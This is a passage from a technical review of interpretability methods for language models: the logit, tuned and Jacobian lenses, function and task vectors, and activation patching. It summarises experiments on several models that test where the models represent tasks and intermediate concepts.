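|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 25% | 54% | 72% | "English", "translate", "Mason" |
| GPT-J | 13% | 66% | 76% | "other", "name", "the" |
| Pythia 12B | 14% | 68% | 80% | "in", "and", "m" |

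Under the logit lens, the top tokens for LLaMA's vector included words for the task that were not in the prompt, which the researchers took as evidence that the vector represents the task. Pythia's vector worked at least as well, but its top tokens were mostly common words and single letters, so the lens alone would not have shown that it represents the task.

### Function vectors

A task vector is a whole residual stream, so it includes much more than the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that bring in the task. They recorded each head's average output at the last position over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. They scored each head by how much the replacement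 raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over tasks and prompts.

In GPT-J they selected the ten highest-scoring of 448 heads. Most were in early-middle layers and attended to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v_t = Σ_h ā_h(t)

Here ā_h(t) is the average output of head h on prompts for task t. The researchers added v_t to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through each model. This table gives average accuracy on six tasks:

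| | Layer | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test used only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer of GPT-J raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5 per cent.

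The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', with different words in place of x, GPT-J wrote the word's opposite 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it.

Function vectors had much less effect in late layers. If a function vector only raised the scores of the right answers, it should still work there. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers further computation in the layers above.

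The lens readings support this. The top tokens for the capital-cities vector included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and those for the past-tense vector included "received" and "changed", so the lens showed what kind of answer to expect. For translation into French it showed only fragments, although that vector worked 44.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers also built new vectors to match these readings, and found that two vectors with nearly the same reading can have very different effects. A vector that matched the top 100 tokens of the antonym vector reached 4.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. For capital cities, the new vector matched the scores of the whole vocabulary almost exactly, but accuracy still fell from 83.2 to 29 per cent.

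Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it was given ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where the vector scored 6 per cent and ten examples scored 45 per cent.

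### Comparing the lens with steering

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 12 tasks and six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average state at the last position with examples minus the average without them. The vectors usually still worked when the wording of the prompt changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors were about 74 per cent accurate with the original wording and with new wordings.

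Nadaf then tested whether adding the vector made the model give right answers, and whether the right answers appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer. Each test counted as a success above 10 per cent. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only the vector in ten, and only the lens in three. In the most striking case, adding the capital-city vector at layer 4 of Llama made it 88 per cent accurate, while the right capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6 per cent of the time at any layer.

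The comparison is imperfect because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector. In the capital-city case, the lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where its reading is the model's actual output. The model was therefore apparently not about to write the capital as its next token, so it is unsurprising that earlier layers did not show it. The scoring also differed, since the lens had to show the answer's first token, while a steered run succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output.

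Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the steered runs, and it still found the right capital at most 7.8 per cent of the time. Scoring probably explains part of this gap, since a model that names the capital has to produce the capital's first token at some point. In five of the ten disputed cases, a small neural network trained on the activations could recover the answer, so the activations contained the information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode.

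In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector for naming an object's colour raised the logit lens's accuracy from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. But in Llama and Gemma, the lens showed almost no effect from successful vectors in the disputed cases.

### How examples become a task

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how a model constructs a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) adds that examples affect one another. When a later example can draw on earlier ones, the function vector improves, mainly because heads attend to better positions. Changes in the information the heads carry help in some tasks and can hurt in others.

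*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that a short prompt can leave the model with a mixture of task vectors. After "sheep → sheep", for instance, it might represent both copying and forming plurals. The paper also finds that when a task is unlike those the model has learned, the model's representation must lie outside the space these vectors span, so not every task has a vector.

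*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a vector has formed only if accuracy with the vector is close to accuracy with examples and higher than accuracy without them. By this standard, Pythia 2.8B hardly had a vector for translating English into Spanish in the 2023 experiment, since its accuracy was 10 per cent without examples, 26 per cent with the vector and 76 per cent with examples.

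The narrowest range of layers comes from Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) trained one vector to change how the model processes the context and another to change how it gives its answer, then let the first vector influence later tokens in only four layers at a time. Layers 12 to 15 alone recovered 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy on yes-or-no questions, layers 16 to 19 recovered 65 per cent, and layers 20 to 31 recovered almost none. Because the vectors were trained for this purpose, the result shows where the model can take in a task from outside, but the model may normally represent the task elsewhere.

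### When the examples are wrong

Examples can also teach a model the wrong thing. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 classified texts with either correct or consistently swapped labels. In the swapped case, every positive review might be labelled "negative". They tested 11 models on 14 datasets and used the logit lens to measure how often each layer favoured the true label, after correcting for the model's general preference for some labels.

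Up to a certain layer, correct and swapped examples gave similar accuracy. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with swapped ones. In GPT-J, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With swapped examples, the reading at layer 16 was more accurate than the final output on all but one dataset.

Reading layer 16 through the lens amounts to ablating all the later layers at once. Halawi and colleagues then removed the attention heads and feed-forward layers after layer 16 separately:

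| GPT-J, average accuracy | Swapped labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads removed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feed-forward layers removed | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both removed | 47.7% | 64.0% |

The late attention heads account for nearly all of the effect in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, however, removing them did not help.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a toy dataset in which, for example, vegetables were labelled "sport". They picked the five heads in GPT-J that attended most to the labels of earlier items of the same kind. Direct logit attribution showed that these heads favoured the false label over the true one by an average of 6.5 logits, while random heads favoured neither. Ablating the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels by an average of 38.9 per cent across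 the 14 datasets, while ablating random heads hardly reduced it.

Swapping the labels is arguably the task that the examples demonstrate, and GPT-J's final layers follow it better than its middle layers do, so it would be too simple to say that the model knew the truth and later abandoned it. The middle layers seem to rely on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". When Halawi and colleagues used "A" and "B" as labels instead, early readings were no better than chance.

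Hendel and colleagues found that inserting a different task vector largely overrode the examples in a model's prompt. In GPT-J, though, attention heads in late layers attend to individual examples and copy their labels, so a model can follow examples without first compressing all of them into one vector.

### Counting letters

Models may also encode information that a task needs and still fail at the task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3. The models did little better than chance, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

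The researchers trained a linear classifier for each letter to predict that letter's count in a word from the residual stream. At the word's last token, the classifiers were over 80 per cent accurate in most layers, even for words they had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The count is therefore decodable, but the classifiers may be detecting how the word is spelled rather than a count the model has made of the letter it was asked about.

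For prompts that the models got wrong, the researchers used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the right count. The gap widened mainly at the end. The final layer raised the probability of the usual wrong answer by about 30 per cent in Qwen and 7 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, they attributed 9 per cent suppression of the right answer to the last layer's attention heads, 8 per cent to its feed-forward part and 4 per cent to the previous layer's feed-forward part.

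This evidence is mostly observational. Because the researchers selected wrong answers, the wrong count had to overtake the right one at some layer, so the informative result is how late the gap grew. Activation patching gave some support, since copying one final-layer head's output from a run on a different prompt weakened Qwen's preference for the right count. But the study did not ablate the suspected components to see whether the model would then count correctly. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

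### Choosing a script

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-2-13B as it wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, the top tokens included "ka", "adu" and "va", the sounds of the word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared. Latin-script forms also appeared in the last ten layers of the newer models they tested, for five target scripts.

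These results come from reading the model's states, but the researchers also intervened on the choice of script. They took separate averages of the states for Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts and in Latin letters, then added the difference between the averages at every layer. This usually switched the script of the output and largely preserved its meaning.

They then used activation patching to find the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. Five heads between layers 20 and 30 had the largest effects. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a Devanagari prompt into a run on romanised Hindi, the output switched to Devanagari 36 per cent of the time if they patched only the first generated token, and every time if they continued patching. Patching smaller groups or random heads did not cause the switch. The switch to Latin letters depended on small contributions from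 many heads rather than on a small group.

The interventions show that these heads can control the script, but not that the model needs the Latin-script form of "tiger" to write the Devanagari one. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove or replace the Latin-script form and see whether the Devanagari word changed.

### Turning speech into text

Some models take in speech as sound tokens and answer in speech. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text, but not trained to transcribe speech. In a model based on Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens mostly gave sound tokens in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and sound tokens again in layers 26 to 28. During the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens gave "London" as text.

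The word being spoken was among the lens's top ten tokens 62 per cent of the time. This measure is generous, because it counts the word if it appears at any layer and at any point while it is being spoken. But other words of similar frequency appeared much less often, and two other decoding methods gave similar or higher rates.

When the researchers trained their own versions, the rate was about 49 per cent for models that started from a text model and then learned from mixed sequences. It fell to about 4 per cent without the mixed sequences and to about 2 per cent without the earlier text training. Too large a share of mixed sequences also reduced the rate, to 3 per cent.

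Models that transcribed more also did better on a test of spoken facts, which required giving a true sentence a higher probability than a false one, such as "The color of a banana is red". The rank correlation between transcription and accuracy was 0.70 for the current word and 0.65 for the next word. Training on text could explain both the transcription and the accuracy, since it teaches a model words and facts. Sternberg and colleagues present the result as an association and note that they did not intervene on the transcriptions to test whether the models use them.

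### Following a task step by step

In small models, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, combined lens readings with the kind of intervention missing from the speech study. They used looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly. The prompt gave a starting item and a list of relations to apply in turn, and training rewarded only the final answer. In one of the two designs they compared, the lens at the final position gave the correct intermediate item after every loop, even for lists longer than any in training. (The Jacobian lens, a corrected lens, has also found unspoken intermediate steps.)

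To test whether the model used these items, the researchers copied in the final position's state from a run with a different item. The model then applied its own next relation to the copied item. The final position therefore held the item, while the instruction for what to do with it came from elsewhere in the prompt.

The relations' own states also affected whether the model could use them. Liang and colleagues took a relation due at step 14 and replaced its state with one from later in the run, after the model had already applied it. The model then took the correct step only 9.4 per cent of the time, although the prompt had not changed. Adding the average difference between the states of due relations and already applied ones restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The model could therefore act on the instruction in the prompt only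 if the relation's state marked it as due.

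## Why does the logit lens fail at some layers, and what do corrected lenses recover?

The logit lens can miss information that a model evidently uses. For instance, Pythia's task vectors worked well even though the lens decoded them mostly as common words and single letters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the lens assumes a middle layer represents each concept with the same direction used at the output. If the layer uses other directions, the reading can be wrong even though the information is intact.

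### A state turned by 90 degrees

In the Paris and Rome example, the stream after layer 2 is (2, 1). The lens gives "Paris", "Rome" and "the" logits of 4, 2 and 3, so it reads "Paris". Suppose instead that the model stores every vector at this layer rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The stream is now (−1, 2), the logits are −2, 4 and 1, and the lens reads "Rome" with a probability of 95 per cent.

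No information has been lost, because turning the vector back, from (x, y) to (y, −x), restores (2, 1) and the reading "Paris". Layer 3 could do this as part of its normal computation. If it turns the stream back and then adds (0.5, −0.5), as in the original example, the final stream is again (2.5, 0.5) and the model gives the same answer with the same probability.

Direct logit attribution is misleading here too. To get from (−1, 2) to (2.5, 0.5), layer 3 must add (3.5, −1.5), which widens the gap between Paris and Rome by 10 logits, compared with only 2 in the original version. The arithmetic is correct, but the method credits layer 3 with an answer that the layer mostly translated.

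The correction is easy to find in this example, but in a real model the stream has hundreds or thousands of numbers and nobody knows the right correction in advance, so researchers have to estimate it.

### How badly the logit lens fails

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the logit lens on models other than GPT-2. On a sample passage, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

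Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens is systematically biased towards some tokens. If a model gives "the" an average probability of 5 per cent over a large text, an unbiased lens should also give it 5 per cent on average, even if it is wrong in individual places. They averaged the lens's and the model's predictions over a text and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically underestimated the probability of the model's most likely tokens by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the same measure gives a difference of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B.

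With a bias this large, a token can rise in the rankings from layer to layer simply because the lens's error on that token shrinks, so the rise is weak evidence of when the model computed the prediction.

Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. First, later layers may add a similar vector to the stream on every prompt. The model can come to rely on this constant, but the lens leaves it out. Second, different layers may represent the same feature differently, which is called representational drift. To look for drift in Pythia 12B, they compared the covariance of the stream at each pair of layers. Covariance describes how much the stream's entries vary and which of them vary together. The covariances were less similar the farther apart the layers were. Two entries with extremely high variance, which first appeared at layer 4, dominated the comparison, but the drift remained after the researchers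 removed them.

This is good evidence that the residual stream changes with depth. It doesn't show that the layers hold the same information in rotated form, because adding new information would also change the covariance.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer l before the usual output step:

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

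The matrix A_l can rotate or stretch the stream, and the bias b_l is a constant vector that represents the average contribution of the later layers. Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p_L and the lens's probabilities q_l. Because the target is the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct, training doesn't push the lens to encode facts that the model lacks.

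In the rotated example, the lens could learn the inverse rotation as A and (0.5, −0.5) as b. It would then turn (−1, 2) into (2.5, 0.5) and give "Paris" a probability of 0.87. This matches the model's output exactly, but the original state after layer 2 was (2, 1), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.67. The tuned lens gives a higher probability because it includes what layer 3 will add.

Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth, in models with up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further.

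The corrected lens also made it possible to run Halawi and colleagues' experiment on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens was too inaccurate to use. When the prompt contained wrongly labelled examples, accuracy again peaked at an early layer and then fell, reaching chance by the final layer.

To check that the lens relies on the same features as the model, the researchers searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens's predictions. They then ablated each direction in the model itself. The sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. The lens therefore doesn't base its predictions on features that the model doesn't use. But a direction can matter to both for different reasons, and the test doesn't establish that the model has already computed the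 predicted token at that layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, took the correction from the model's own computation instead of training it to match the output. They asked how a small change in the stream at one layer would change the final stream. The Jacobian matrix gives the answer for a particular prompt, as it does in Query Lens, and the Jacobian lens uses its average:

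J_l = average of ∂x_(L,t′) / ∂x_(l,t)

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect is measured, which can be the same position or any later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to what models learn from in their initial training. The reading is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_l x_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the rotated example, layer 3 turns any small change back by 90 degrees, and the constant it adds does not affect the derivative, so J is the inverse rotation. The Jacobian lens turns (−1, 2) into (2, 1) and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.67, which is the original reading after layer 2, without layer 3's contribution.

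Gurnee and colleagues averaged across contexts because the same direction can have different effects in different contexts. They wanted to find what a state generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in a single prompt. They included later positions because a concept may affect a word much later in the text. In their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

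For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model's task was to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the top token in several layers was "orange". Near the end of the model, the top token became the next token of the sentence.

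The paper's layer numbers are percentages of depth. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38 per cent of the way through the model. Neighbouring samples are about four percentage points apart, so the boundaries are approximate. In a 32-layer model, 38 per cent would be around layer 12, but the useful range may start elsewhere in a different model. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, follows the same convention and takes its readings about two-thirds of the way through, at layer 40 of 60 in one model and layer 27 of 40 in another.

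### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the model's next token, such as "spider" in the question about legs. The sets covered two-step questions, associations, several languages, arithmetic, planned rhymes and spelling mistakes. A lens counted as recovering a concept if the word for it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and the researchers combined the results across a range of k values into one score.

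The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations, but substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

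The score counts a success at any layer, so it can't show which lens finds a concept at the right depth. The researchers also chose single-token concepts, which suit all three methods.

Researchers tested whether the model uses what the lenses find by ablating the direction that each lens associates with the intermediate concept. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much (measured by KL divergence) as ablating either of the other two directions.

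They also swapped the concepts "spider" and "ant" by measuring how much of each lens direction the state contained and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. In a set of 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded less often in all three models.

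Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers used the concept to compute the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8".

The ranking reverses when the goal is to predict the model's next token:

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
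|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | None | Trained to match the output | Average derivative |
| Recovering unspoken concepts | Second | Worst | Best |
| Effect of ablating its directions, on two-step questions | About half | About half | Largest |
| Predicting the next token | Second at most depths | Best | Worst |

Gurnee and colleagues consider the last row an advantage, since they designed the Jacobian lens to show the steps before an answer. That is reasonable, but it means no single test can show which lens is more accurate, because a lens that predicts the output well can describe a middle layer badly, and vice versa.

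### A bias term that ignores the input

In one of the paper's examples, the model answers a question by identifying Mars and then giving its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58 per cent of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent onwards, and "Mars" sometimes appeared further down its list, below predictions of the output.

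In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens almost entirely because its bias term b_l added the same vector to every state. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. The directions that the two lenses associated with each token were also close, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. The matrix A_l was therefore doing almost nothing at these depths.

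A constant bias term can improve predictions without containing any information about the prompt. If "Paris" were the answer to most prompts in the small example, a bias term of (3, 0) would improve the lens's average score by pushing every reading towards "Paris". But each reading would mostly reflect what is common in the training text.

This finding suggests that some of the tuned lens's better scores in early layers are not evidence that it decodes those layers well. The finding may not apply equally to the models in the 2023 study, which did not separate the effects of the bias term and the matrix. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, which trained small models with neurons designed to be interpretable, reports that a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8 per cent to 30–36 per cent.

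### Why a derivative can avoid skipping ahead

Anthropic published outside reviews of the Jacobian lens as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why a derivative might work better than a fitted prediction. Suppose a later layer adds a vector for "red" whenever the amount of "Mars" in the stream is above 1. "Mars" and "red" then occur together across many prompts, so a lens fitted to the output will learn to read "red" from "Mars". But if the amount of "Mars" is already 3, raising it to 3.01 doesn't change what the later layer adds, so the derivative leaves "red" out.

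The explanation depends on how the states are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the states x follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and f is the function that the later layers compute, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit, so for Gaussian states the average derivative equals that slope. In the Mars example, if the states followed a bell curve, some prompts would be so close to the threshold that a tiny change switches "red" on, and these would make up for all the prompts where the derivative is zero. The two methods give different results if "Mars" is usually either clearly present or clearly absent, with few states in between.

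Real states seem to be far from Gaussian. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two matrices for the layers of small 12-layer models. Their cosine similarity was 0.44 on real states, but 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance.

Yan and colleagues treat the difference as an error because they judge the lens by how well it approximates the later states. The error was largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, which may partly explain the poor readings there. Nanda thinks the same difference stops the lens from showing the answer too early. They disagree about what the lens is for, and the comparison on unspoken concepts favours Nanda's view, at least in the middle layers.

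Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average Jacobian. Many of these pairs connect a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, much of the text. When they built the lens from only the top 10 to 20 per cent of positions, it recovered intermediate concepts better, apparently because averaging over everything adds noise.

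### What the Jacobian lens cannot show

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only show concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The readings are also unordered lists, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any indication of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readings, even in the middle layers.

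The lens may show a concept that is irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language appeared in the readings at similar rates across tasks. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

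The lens can also miss information that the model is using. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of their length. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The lens's directions also account for at most about 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, and much of the rest could contain information that the lens cannot translate into words.

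The largest gap in the lens's coverage is the first third of the model. Its readings were useful from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth, a range that the paper compares to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness. Before that, they were mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether the early layers contain little that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

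They did find a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the model's state changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The boundary therefore seems to be a real feature of Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing readable.

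Later work suggests that the method itself causes some of these failures. *U-Space* describes a variant called the R-Lens, which changes how derivatives pass back through the layers so that fewer errors build up. This gives cleaner readings of earlier layers. But *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the places where the lens fails can reveal something about a model's architecture. Both could be true, so an unreadable layer needs to be tested with more than one method.

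### Attempts to replicate the results

Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 sequences. This is far fewer than the original 1,000, but Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses. The team had to write new test prompts, and the results were mixed:

| Prompt set | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Several languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
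| Spelling mistakes | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks mistakes in the experiment or Qwen being a weaker model may have caused the two failures. The result for two-step questions is harder to interpret because the direction for "Paris" might be close to the sum of "France" and a general direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer without the model taking a second step. In Claude, the earlier effect of intermediate swaps is evidence against this explanation, but the team could not rule it out in Qwen. The boundaries between groups of layers were also less clear in Qwen than in Claude.

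Nanda also points out that a version of the lens that measures effects only at the same position scored just slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the improvement therefore came from including later positions, not from correcting the directions alone.

An independent test on GPT-2 measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the lens to more text did not help.

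The original paper also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, so this result is consistent with it. But the lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions ahead, which is a bigger problem because the method averages over later positions. The test did not include unspoken concepts, which are the lens's main use. GPT-2 is also the model for which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues describe as working reasonably well there. The safest conclusion is that the Jacobian lens's advantage is not universal and that nobody has shown it for small models.

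Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and would like more data on how often it gives false positives.

### Is the answer there but rotated, or not there yet?

Oskin's experiments suggest that, unlike in the rotated example, the middle layer often doesn't have the answer yet. He trained nine 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters each, which differed only in their random starting points, and analysed the five that were usable. On average, the model's final choice reached first place in the logit lens and stayed there from layer 9.2 onwards. At 39 per cent of positions, this happened only at the last layer.

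Oskin tested whether the late layers rotate an existing answer into place by finding the single rotation that best explained how the residual stream changed between layers 8 and 11. It accounted for only 38 per cent of the change, and 64 per cent of the resulting state was new content that no rotation could have produced. (These figures measure different things, so they need not add up to 100.) The vector also grew to 1.74 times its original length, whereas a rotation would have left its length unchanged. The late layers were therefore mostly adding the answer rather than rotating one that was already there.

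The directions that represented concepts still rotated by about 29 degrees from one middle layer to the next, while staying nearly perpendicular to the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. A corrected lens can compensate for this rotation. But if it shows the final answer several layers before the model adds that answer to the residual stream, the lens may be predicting it from other information in the stream.

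Oskin argues that a model benefits from keeping its intermediate work away from the output directions. Attention averages information from many positions, and if that information included next-token predictions, the predictions for different words would blur together. To test this, he took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them 10 degrees towards the output directions. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When he removed the averaging across positions, the two rotations did almost equal damage.

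This is strong evidence that attention's vectors need to stay away from the output directions in these models, although larger models may differ. It also suggests that the logit lens's failures in middle layers are partly a side effect of good design. Oskin trained models to make the logit lens find the final answer at every layer, and their performance got steadily worse as he increased the training pressure. At the strongest pressure, accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage fell from 27 to 14 per cent.

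### At which layer does information appear?

The layer where information seems to appear depends on the lens. In the Mars example, a researcher who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the model retrieves the colour before it identifies the planet.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* gives a similar example for the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which its 12-layer model completes with "worst". The logit lens, applied to what each layer added, showed related words only from layer 9. The tuned lens showed "worst" six layers earlier, at layer 3, and "opposite" at layer 5. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the tuned lens, because the logit lens readings all came from the last position while the tuned ones came from whichever position looked most relevant. "Worst" also ranked only fifth at layer 3, behind words such as "confusion" and "highlight".

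The logit lens linked 38.7 per cent of that model's feed-forward units to a recognisable category of words. Using a learned lens as well raised the share to 65.3 per cent, so about a third of the units matched no category under either method. Many of these unmatched units still responded to specific kinds of input.

A claim about a layer is more convincing when a method that doesn't rely on the lens points to the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", which requires the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. Under the Jacobian lens, 21 became the top-ranked reading at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching then showed that the model depended on each number at about the depth where it had appeared in the lens. Nanda's team could not reproduce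 the arithmetic readings in Qwen, so these depths may be specific to Claude.

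## Does a readable layer do the work, and is it the right place to edit?

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out a sum, the Jacobian lens and activation patching pointed to roughly the same depths. Often nobody has made such a comparison. Researchers may then be wrong to infer that a model uses information at some layer because a lens can read it there, or that a layer is the right one to edit because the model uses information there.

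### Readable but not used

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true. They searched the weights for neurons and other directions that strongly raise or lower the scores of words for truth or falsity. They then replaced each one's activation with its activation on a matching statement of the opposite truth value, and measured the change in the model's verdict.

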